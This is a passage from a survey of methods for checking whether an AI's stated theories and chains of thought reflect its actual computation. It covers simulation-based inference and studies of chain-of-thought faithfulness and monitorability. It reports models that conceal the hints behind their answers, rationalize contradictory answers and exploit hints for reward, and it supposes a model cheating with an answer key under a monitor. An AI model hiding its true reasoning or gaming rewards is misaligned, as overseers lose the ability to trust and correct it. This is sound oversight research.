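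In all these studies, the observer predicts which answer the model will give. A test of a scientist AI would have to compare probabilities instead. An observer who expects "recovers" for a patient at a good hospital is right whether the network outputs a probability of 0.60 or 0.75, so scoring only the answers would miss the hospital's effect on the probability.

### Learning the prior

Developers could build re-derivation into the AI instead of testing for it afterwards. Paul Christiano proposed a design called learning the prior, in which people make predictions from written background claims. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version.

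Suppose developers have the records of many adults who took the drug and want predictions for children. An ordinary network would learn from the adults and extend what it learned to children in some way that nobody chose. In Christiano's design, the system first searches for a text, Z, that makes people good at predicting the adults' outcomes. In symbols, it looks for the Z that maximizes

log P_H(Z) + Σ_i log P_H(y_i | x_i, Z)

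P_H(Z) is how plausible people find the text before they see the data. P_H(y_i | x_i, Z) is the probability that someone who has read the text gives to the actual outcome of patient i. Suppose people think a text is one eighth as probable with a claim about hospitals as without it. Including the claim then lowers log₂ P_H(Z) by 3 bits. If the claim lets readers predict 0.75 for some patients and 0.45 for others, instead of 0.60 for everyone, it raises the log probability of the outcomes by an average of 0.069 bits per patient, so the system should include it once there are more than about 43 patients.

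People then use the chosen text to make predictions for a random sample of the children, and a network learns to imitate those predictions for the rest. The network only has to generalize from some children to others in the same group, because people have already used the text and their own judgement to generalize from adults to children. If the network used the hospital's name when the text gave people no reason to, its predictions would differ from theirs and training would correct it. Developers could check this at any time by asking people to make predictions for a few more randomly chosen children.

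A text covering everything relevant to medicine would be far too long for anyone to read before each prediction. People would need help from AI to use it, and the developers would have to trust that help. The developers might also need to store the background claims in a form other than text. A later review, *notes on learning the prior*, treats how to represent them as the central issue. If they are stored in another neural network, people can no longer read them. The search could also favour a text containing persuasive falsehoods, provided they led people to good predictions for adults. *Imitative Generalisation* acknowledges that serious open questions make the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

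### What the reader already knows

People are supposed to use their own knowledge in Christiano's design, but in a re-derivation test that knowledge can hide what the hypothesis leaves out. Suppose the reader is a doctor who knows that patients at good hospitals do better. The doctor reads the receptor theory, which doesn't mention hospitals, then notices the hospital's name in the record and predicts 0.75, exactly what the network predicted.

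The table shows this doctor's predictions under four conditions. Without the theories, the doctor has no reason to think the drug works and starts from a 0.30 chance of recovery. The last column is the average disagreement with the network.

| What the doctor sees | Good hospital | Weaker hospital | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories and full record | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.000 |
| Full record only | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.318 |
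| Theories and the variables they name | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.069 |
| The same variables, no theories | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.346 |

Only the third row shows that the theories leave something out. In that row, the experimenter has removed everything from the record that the theories don't name. The first row alone would suggest that the theories are complete, and comparing it with the second shows only that they contribute a great deal. So it is important to restrict what the reader sees, as well as to include a reader who gets no hypothesis.

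Chen and colleagues tell readers to follow the explanation wherever it is relevant and to use common sense for whatever it leaves out. This rule is sensible for testing whether explanations help people in practice, but wrong for measuring unstated knowledge, because readers would fill in the gaps that the experimenter is looking for.

Comparing against a reader who gets no hypothesis also has a limitation. If that reader could already predict the network perfectly, even a true and complete hypothesis would not improve the predictions. This may partly explain why explanations did not help strong observers in *Would this change your answer?*.

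A weaker reader has less knowledge to fill gaps in the hypothesis, but is also more likely to misapply it. GPT-4 stated rules for the colour puzzles that a program could apply but GPT-4 itself couldn't, so a reader of that ability would have made good hypotheses look incomplete. As in an intervention test, the experimenter should first check that the reader can apply such rules. Using several readers of different strengths also helps, since an explanation that helps weak readers and misleads strong ones would look good or bad depending on which reader the experimenter chose.

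The cleanest remedy is to use an invented domain, because nobody can guess the effects of an imaginary drug on an imaginary disease. The preferences that Plunkett and colleagues gave their fictional shoppers were unguessable too, because they were random. The experimenters could simulate patients, make recovery depend on both a receptor and an unnamed clinic, and train a small scientist AI on the records. Because they would know the right theory in advance, they could check whether the test detects the clinic when the stated hypotheses omit it. But a network trained on an invented world has no medical literature to draw on, so it would have far less unstated knowledge than one trained on real text. A good result would therefore validate the test, but would not show that a full-sized system states most of what it uses.

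## Does the inference network agree with the theory it is meant to apply?

In simulation-based inference, scientists write a theory as a simulator, a program that generates artificial data, and train a neural network to infer the hidden quantities behind real data. This is the closest existing parallel to a scientist AI that states a theory and predicts with an inference network. Because the theory is a program, researchers can measure how closely the network follows it.

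Gravitational-wave astronomy is a well-studied example. When two black holes merge, they send out ripples in space, which detectors record as a faint signal mixed with noise. The theory combines general relativity's prediction of the signal, a description of the noise, and a prior over about fifteen quantities, such as the masses of the black holes and their distance from Earth. The theory is fixed in advance, and the network only takes in the recording and returns a posterior for these quantities.

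### Tests on simulated data

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) explains why checking whether a network recovers a known value from one simulated dataset can mislead. Suppose a quantity has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and measuring it adds noise with variance 1. The true value is 0, but the measurement is 2.1. The correct posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so the true value is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. A faulty program that sets both variances to 10 gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.24. The true value is then only 0.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the faulty program looks better than the correct one.

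Simulation-based calibration avoids this by using many cases:

1. Draw a true value from the theory's prior.
2. Simulate data from that value.
3. Give the data to the network and draw several values from its posterior.
4. Count how many of these are lower than the true value. This count is the rank.
5. Repeat many times and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the network applies the theory correctly, the true value and the drawn values come from the same distribution, so every rank of the true value among the draws is equally likely. With nine draws per round, each rank from 0 to 9 should occur about 100 times in 1,000 rounds. If the network is overconfident, its posteriors are too narrow and the true value is often below or above all nine draws, so ranks 0 and 9 are too common. If its posteriors are too wide, the middle ranks are too common.

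A coverage test checks how often the network's ranges contain the true value. For example, its 95% ranges should contain the true value in about 4,750 of 5,000 simulated cases. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, ran this test on seven problems, including queues, epidemics and merging black holes, using about 1,000 to 131,000 training simulations. Every method they tested was overconfident in at least one setting, and training on many simulations didn't always fix this. Averaging five separately trained networks consistently improved coverage, but not always by enough. Hermans and colleagues consider overconfidence worse than excessive caution because it can lead scientists to rule out the true value.

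A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior will pass both tests, as Hermans and colleagues point out for coverage. Researchers therefore also need to measure how much the network's answers improve on the prior.

Inference networks are still often overconfident. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) reports good calibration on most of its test problems, but clear overconfidence on one where the model also had to generate 92 irrelevant measurements. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), which pairs executable theories with an inference network, found slightly overconfident answers in 200 test cases. *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) describes such methods as generally prone to overconfidence and adjusts the network's posteriors after training.

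Good average performance also doesn't guarantee a good answer for the one dataset a scientist cares about. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) narrows the test by drawing the true values from the posterior for the observed data instead of from the prior, so the simulated cases resemble the real one more closely.

### Reweighting a single answer

If the theory provides a formula for the likelihood, researchers can check and correct the network's answer to a single question. They draw samples from the network's posterior and give each one a weight:

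w_i = prior(θ_i) × likelihood(data | θ_i) / q(θ_i | data)

Here θ_i is the sampled value and q is the probability density the network assigned to it. The weight is large when q is too low and small when q is too high.

Suppose a theory holds that every patient has the same unknown chance of recovery, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Eight of ten patients recover. The network proposes four values for the unknown chance:

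| Proposed chance of recovery | Prior × likelihood | Network's density | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.121 | 2.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.233 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.302 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

The plain average of the four values is 0.65. The weighted average is 0.76, which is close to the exact answer of 0.75. Reweighting has mostly corrected the network's error, but the result now depends heavily on one sample. The effective sample size measures this:

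n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² = 0.67² / (0.02² + 0.05² + 0.10² + 0.50²) = 0.449 / 0.263 ≈ 1.7

Four equal weights would give 4, so the network's efficiency is 1.7/4, or 43%.

Reweighting can't restore values that the network never proposes. If the theory favoured two separate groups of values and the network sampled only one, the weights could be nearly equal, so the efficiency would look excellent. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) expect this to be rare because their training heavily penalizes a network for giving almost no probability to values that the theory allows.

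The method was used on 42 black-hole mergers, with 100,000 samples for each and two different approximations of the signal that general relativity predicts. The median efficiency was 10.9% with one approximation and 4.4% with the other, which still leaves thousands of effective samples. The second approximation is so slow to compute that a conventional analysis of one merger would take months, while the network and reweighting together took about ten hours.

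Very low efficiency also served as a warning. It was about 0.001% for a recording that contained a burst of detector noise and no signal, and about 0.01% for data the researchers had altered to mislead the network. For one real merger, it was 0.1% with one approximation and 0.4% with the other. That recording contains a glitch, but Dax and colleagues note that both approximations may also describe the merger poorly, so the low efficiency could be due to the network or the theory.

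### Results since 2025

Newer networks handle more varied data, but their efficiency is not generally higher. Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, trained one network to analyse 48 mergers under 17 combinations of detectors and frequency ranges. Its median efficiency was 4.2%, compared with 1.4% for a less flexible network. Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues (2026), in *BilbyFlow*, report a median efficiency of 7% across 38 mergers, 29 of which were above 1%.

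*Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (Su, Yang and Wang, 2026) added six quantities that measure departures from general relativity, for a total of 21. The times in the table exclude training.

| Merger | Samples | Effective samples | Efficiency | Time with network | Time with conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GW150914 | 350,000 | 4,231 | 1.21% | 38 minutes | 177 hours |
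| GW250114 | 2,500,000 | 1,037 | 0.041% | 4.4 hours | 238 hours |

After reweighting, the results agreed closely with the conventional ones for both mergers. The second signal was about three times as strong relative to the noise. Stronger signals narrow the posterior, so the network has to be more precise to match it. Kofler and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where median efficiency fell from 26.9% with one detector to 3.3% with three. In *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026), a study of signals that a planned space detector should record, efficiency fell to 0.05% in one case, although the network had still narrowed the range of possibilities by a factor of about 10¹³.

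A scientist AI may face the same difficulty. Its network could be a good guide to roughly what a theory implies but a poor substitute for the exact calculation when there is a lot of evidence. Astronomers are still cautious about using networks for their official catalogue. *GWTC-5.0* (2026) reports results from conventional methods and uses a network only to cross-check them.

### Agreement with a faulty theory

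A network can apply a theory correctly and still give wrong answers if the theory is wrong. Pinchbeck and colleagues added simulated signals to artificial noise that matched the theory's assumptions and to real noise recorded by the detectors. The reweighted posteriors were well calibrated in the artificial noise but slightly overconfident about extreme values in the real noise, because real detectors don't behave exactly as the theory assumes. Efficiency was about the same in both cases, so only testing with known signals in real noise could detect the problem.

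Sometimes the formula that researchers use as the standard is wrong. Before analysing a recording, astronomers fade it in and out, and their usual likelihood included a factor to compensate for the lost power. *Inference with finite time series II* (2025) showed that this factor biases the results. In one analysis that *GWTC-4.0* (2026) describes, correcting the error made the posteriors 7% wider. Kofler and colleagues say that the 2022 study of 42 mergers had also mishandled the factor, which probably lowered its efficiencies, so some of the apparent disagreement between network and theory may have come from the formula.

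*Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) offers a separate test of whether a simulator fits real data. For a scientist AI, too, whether the theory fits the data has to be a separate question from whether the network follows the theory.

### Theories without a likelihood

These checks require a theory precise enough to generate data, and reweighting also requires a likelihood that someone can compute.

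| Form of the theory | Calibration and coverage tests | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Program with a likelihood formula | Yes | Yes |
| Program that can only simulate data | Yes | No |
| Sentence in ordinary language | Only after someone translates it into numbers | Only after someone translates it into numbers |

"The drug blocks the receptor" doesn't specify how probable it is that eight of ten patients recover, so the likelihood depends on how a reader interprets the sentence. A reader who takes it to mean that each patient has a 0.8 chance of recovery gets a likelihood of 0.30, while a reader who takes it to mean 0.95 gets 0.07, a difference of about a factor of four.

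The scientist AI's own network could do the translating, but then the calibration test would only measure whether the network is consistent with itself. A network that translates the sentence into a 0.95 chance of recovery would simulate patients who recover 95% of the time, and could then make correct inferences about them. It would pass the test as easily as a network that translates the sentence into a 0.8 chance.

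The checks therefore apply best to executable theories. Developers could also test the network on established theories that already have simulators, such as those in epidemiology, by comparing its estimates with the exact ones. Good results would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show that the network handles a new theory written in prose equally well.

### How the network helps to choose its theories

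In gravitational-wave research, people choose the theory that the network applies. Bengio and colleagues expect that the network in a scientist AI may also have to estimate how well each theory fits the data, so it may help choose the theories it is supposed to follow.

In the drug example, the trial results favour theory A over theory B by a ratio of 1.5, which gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a prediction of 0.60. Suppose the network overestimates the probability of the results under theory A by a factor of six. The ratio becomes 9, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the theories now imply

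0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

If the network's direct answer is also 0.75, it agrees exactly with the theories, although both are wrong, and the gap of 0.15 that would have alerted a user is gone. Further training on simulated data wouldn't help, because the system would simulate 90% of its patients from theory A and the network would learn 0.75 again.

The network's limits can also cause it to give a true theory too little weight. Bengio and colleagues point out that a detailed theory may give high probability to only a few arrangements of the facts, which a network with limited computing power will have difficulty finding. It will then underestimate how well the theory fits. Suppose the data have a probability of 0.01 under the true theory and 0.002 under its only rival. With equal priors, the true theory should have a weight of 0.83. If the network underestimates the true theory's likelihood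 tenfold, the weight falls to 0.33.

Bengio and colleagues see a benefit in favouring theories that the network can use. The system would switch from quantum mechanics to chemical theories for large molecules, and to biological theories for living things, much as human scientists do. This is a reasonable way to get useful predictions, but a theory's weight then partly reflects how easily the network can use the theory, and a reader may mistake the weight for a measure of evidence alone.

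Outside data can partly resolve this circularity. If 60% of new patients recover, a forecast of 0.60 beats one of 0.75 by about 0.078 bits per patient. After 100 patients, the outcomes would typically favour 0.60 by about 200 to 1. The patients must be new because the system has already used the old records to weigh its theories. But their outcomes can show only that the final number is wrong. To find out whether theory A has too much weight, researchers would need evidence about the receptor itself, such as a laboratory measurement.

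Researchers could also use the method that exposed the faulty noise theory. They would add an artificial effect of known size to real medical records and check whether the system gives the correct theory the right weight. A second network could provide another estimate of the likelihoods, but it might make the same mistakes if it was trained on the same data.

### When following the theory costs accuracy

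A network that also learns from real data can predict better than its theory, in which case forcing it to agree with the theory makes it less accurate. In the drug example, making the network predict 0.60 for every patient would lose the 0.069 bits per patient it gains from information about the hospital.

Weather forecasting is the best-known real case. A conventional forecast applies the equations of physics to current measurements to calculate how the atmosphere will change. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, learned to forecast from about four decades of past weather. It beat the leading European physical model on about 90% of the measures its developers compared. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own neural network alongside its physical model since 2025.

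The physics could still be right. Physical models divide the atmosphere into cells too large to represent individual clouds, so they use approximate rules for clouds, and a network can learn to avoid the resulting errors. The network's forecast may therefore be closer than the physical model's to what the exact equations imply. GraphCast also depended on physics indirectly, since its training data came from combining old measurements with a physical model.

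A scientist AI might similarly state the correct equations beside a weather forecast that no one could reproduce by solving them. The forecast's extra accuracy would come from patterns that the equations don't describe. Requiring the forecast to match the equations would make it easier to explain but less accurate, and so less useful to someone preparing for a storm.

Some methods compromise by combining an explicit theory with learned components. NeuralGCM, a Google model from 2024, solves the equations for large-scale air movements and uses neural networks for smaller processes such as clouds. Its forecasts for one to ten days ahead were competitive with those of purely neural models. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) keeps the simulator and adds an explicit model of how real data depart from it. If a scientist AI reported its theories' prediction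 separately from its best prediction, the gap between them could likewise prompt scientists to look for a better theory.

Researchers who find a departure from a theory would first have to check that it isn't due to chance. Su and colleagues did this for the gravitational-wave signal GW150914, whose data seemed to depart slightly from general relativity. They simulated 1,000 similar signals in which general relativity was exactly true and found a departure at least as large in 11.5% of them, so the real one is weak evidence against the theory. Analysing the simulations one after another would have taken about 20 years by the conventional method, at 177 hours each, but would take less than a month with the network, at 38 minutes each.

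## What studies of chain of thought have found

Most of the evidence on whether explanations in ordinary language match an AI's computation comes from studies of chain of thought, the text a language model writes before its final answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, often thousands of words. Many researchers treat this text as an explanation of the answer. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

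### Three different properties

Studies of whether chain of thought is "faithful" have measured at least three properties: whether the text mentions what influenced the answer, whether the answer depends on the text, and whether a monitor (a person or second AI that reads the text) can tell from it what the model is doing.

A chain of thought can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a language model gives the patient at the good hospital a 0.75 chance of recovery, and the hospital's name influenced this number. The table shows three chains of thought the model might write.

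| Chain of thought | Mentions the hospital? | Does the answer depend on the text? | Can a monitor tell that the hospital mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This hospital gets good results, so 0.75", written after the model had settled on 0.75 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Recovery is 0.95 under theory A and 0.45 under theory B, so 0.75", where the hospital raised both figures | No | Yes | No |
| "300 of the last 400 patients recovered, so 0.75", using the hospital's own figures | No | Yes | Yes, if it has the hospital's records |

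### Planting a hint

The best-known figures come from tests of whether a chain of thought mentions something that influenced the model's answer. The experimenter asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

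Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the worked examples in the prompt always had the right answer in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards that position, but their chains of thought gave other reasons. A later blog post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, takes this as evidence against the simple idea that the question produces the chain of thought and the chain of thought alone produces the answer. That may be too strong, because the pattern in the examples could have changed which arguments the model wrote down, and the answer could then have followed from those arguments.

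Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six types of hint to test whether reasoning models mention the hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often to earn reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

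Reasoning models still do better on this test than ordinary ones. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

Young ran the largest of these experiments, on 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. With text hints, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. In a second method, Young searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and gave only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

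| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
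| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |

The row for the professor shows how much the results depend on the definition of acknowledgement. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in Claude's judgement only about half of the texts presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Percentages from different studies can be compared only if they count the same thing. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and updates to the model could all have contributed.

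The figure in the last row may also be too low, because it may include answers that changed by chance, where the hint had no influence for the model to report. Only 11% of answers changed with the hint about an earlier answer. If rewording a question is enough to change a model's answer 9% of the time, and a third of those changes land on the hinted option, then chance would produce about 180 of the 650 cases.

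Averaged over all the hints, the rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a short final answer also has less room to mention the hint.

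Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn what useful knowledge a model used, such as the hospital's record.

Zaman and Srivastava object that this kind of test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. That is a fair objection to calling an explanation false because it omits the hint, but a reader who wanted to know about the hint still won't learn about it from the explanation.

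*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* extends the test to cases where the model keeps its correct answer despite a misleading cue, which make up 67% to 76% of the total. Many models fail to mention the cue in these cases too, but it is less clear that they should, since they may have ignored it.

The test may also be getting less useful. According to *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, Anthropic has reported in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, that Claude Opus 4 uses such clues much less than earlier models and in some settings hardly ever. That leaves few switched answers to measure. As its title indicates, the post disputes that the method has stopped working.

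### Cutting and corrupting the text

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by changing the chain. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences. In one test, the researchers cut each chain off after every sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

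In one example, the model's answer clearly depended on its written reasoning. The question stated that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly answered 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead.

The first two columns below give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or altered the text.

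| Task | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model depended heavily on its chain of thought for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. It could also depend on its chain of thought without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, the chain of thought often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so it must have made right answers wrong almost as often as it corrected wrong ones.

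Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a chain of thought could improve accuracy other than through its meaning. To test whether the extra words help by giving the model more time to compute, they replaced the text with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy. To test whether the model encodes hidden information in its choice of words, they paraphrased the text, and accuracy stayed about the same on nearly every task.

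Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than one with 175 billion did. In a separate experiment, models relied less on the reasoning for easier sums. This is probably because a model that can find the answer in one pass doesn't need to write anything down.

Reasoning models write much longer texts, with more repetition. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) truncated texts that averaged 2,391 tokens (word fragments). Keeping only the first three quarters barely reduced accuracy. With only the first quarter, nearly half of the originally correct answers remained correct. So the answers depended on the text, but mostly on its earlier parts.

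*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) turns the cutting test into a score. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer when it has only the first k tokens of its text, and p_T the probability when it has all T of them. The score is

CIR = (1/T) × Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Suppose the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.5 throughout the first half of the text and 0.99 throughout the second half. Each cut in the first half contributes about 0.28 bits and those in the second half contribute nothing, so the score is about 0.14. If cutting the text never changes the probability, the score is 0.

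A high score is hard to interpret because cutting a text also removes information. *CRoS* (2026) points out that the answer may change only because the model then has to guess. A low score is also ambiguous, since the model may redo the missing work internally. The test with added mistakes has a similar problem, since a model that reads its text carefully may notice and correct the mistake.

Replacing part of the text while leaving the rest in place avoids some of this. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced single steps with steps of the same length from other questions. For one class of step, picked out by a detector, this changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a random step lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Even that effect is small, probably more because other steps repeat the same information than because the model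 doesn't use the text. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing one important step often has little effect because the model can recover the answer from the others. As with two wordings of the receptor theory, the experimenter has to change all the steps that carry the same information.

Most chains of thought end with a line like "so the answer is C", which a model may simply copy. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that a model reading a finished text mainly follows this explicit statement, even if it did work through the earlier steps when it wrote them. An experimenter who corrupts an earlier step but leaves the last line alone could then wrongly conclude that the step never mattered. Lanham and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem. They didn't paraphrase whole texts at once, because the answer almost always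 appears near the end and the model would have repeated it. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the experimenter prevents this copying by corrupting a step and deleting everything after it.

### Contradictory reasons for ordinary questions

Hints and edited texts are artificial, so researchers have also looked for unfaithful reasoning in normal use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and the same question with the films swapped. The correct answer is "yes" for exactly one question in each pair. The models answered each question ten times.

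One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no 99% of the time, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no 63% of the time, often on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

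Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 1.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning models had lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it could reason for up to 1,024 tokens. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, its rate was slightly higher. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the questions are still ambiguous, so the lowest rates are too small to interpret with confidence.

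Some of the unfaithful pairs might reflect differences in recall rather than rationalization, since a change in wording could make a model recall the wrong release date and then reason honestly from it. But in a typical model, about 18% of the unfaithful pairs used the same facts both times and changed only the argument, which a difference in recall can't explain. The researchers could also partly detect the leaning in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

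These results are evidence about whether the text mentions what influenced the answer, but not much evidence about whether the answer depends on the text. If a leaning towards "yes" causes a model to write down the wrong release date, the answer may still follow from that date, and correcting the date might well correct the answer. This case would be like the second chain of thought in the hospital example.

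The low rates could also understate how often the stated reasoning is unfaithful, because the method detects only influences that produce contradictions. A model that judged which of two films was newer by which was more famous would pick the same film whichever order the question named them in, so it would pass the test even if its written reasoning cited only release dates. The test would miss the hospital's influence for the same reason.

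Arcuschin and colleagues found a different kind of mismatch when they examined models' correct answers to 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. Some solutions contained a plainly illogical step that the model presented as sound. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, found that it failed, and claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The same model judged this step invalid in a separate conversation. When models re-solved problems where this had happened, 65% of the new solutions contained such a step, compared with 18.8% for problems in general, so these weren't random slips. Reasoning models again took such steps less often than ordinary models from the same developers.

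Arcuschin and colleagues consider chain of thought more useful for rejecting bad answers than for certifying good ones, because a reader can catch an illogical step without knowing anything about the network.

### When the model needs the text

The hints in most of these experiments are easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is C" can act on it without writing anything, so it isn't surprising that the text often omits the hint. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, looked at harder cases in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models questions they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue, and checked whether an automated monitor could tell from the text that they had used the clue.

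METR's progress report for June to August 2025 summarized its finding that when a model needed chain of thought to make use of a clue, its text almost always contained enough for the monitor to detect that it had used the clue. Suppose the clue is an equation whose solution gives the right option. A model that can't solve the equation in one pass has to write out the steps, and a monitor that recognizes those steps can trace the answer to the clue, even if the text never says "I used the clue". METR suggests thinking of chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses for working, rather than as its account of its own reasoning.

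This explains how models can rarely mention hints in some studies and be monitored successfully in others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% rate of mention comes mostly from hints that were simple to follow, whereas METR's result concerns clues that required work. METR's result also depends on the model needing its scratchpad to reach the answer, since otherwise it could leave the scratchpad blank.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) states that monitoring can work only if the chain of thought contains information about the output that the prompt doesn't. Formally, the conditional mutual information I(Z; O | X) must be greater than zero, where X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought and O is the output.

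Suppose a model cheats on a certain task in half of its runs, and its text mentions the answer key in 80% of those runs and in none of the others. Before reading the text, a monitor has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the model will cheat. Texts that mention the key, 40% of the total, remove all of that uncertainty. After any other text, the chance of cheating is one in six, which leaves 0.65 bits. The text therefore provides 1 − 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.61 bits of information on average. A weak monitor may extract less because it misinterprets the text. This figure also doesn't show that the text caused the output, since a text that merely accompanies cheating would be just as informative.

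*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, tests monitors on a wider range of tasks. Some require the monitor to detect an outside influence on the answer, while others require it to identify the steps the model took or predict a property of the outcome. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reuses six of these tests. For example, the monitor reads the chain of thought without the final answer and has to identify which theorems the model applied, or predict whether the model will claim to have finished a task when information was missing. The OpenAI study found that monitors did better with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. It describes the leading models as generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

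### Harder problems without visible reasoning

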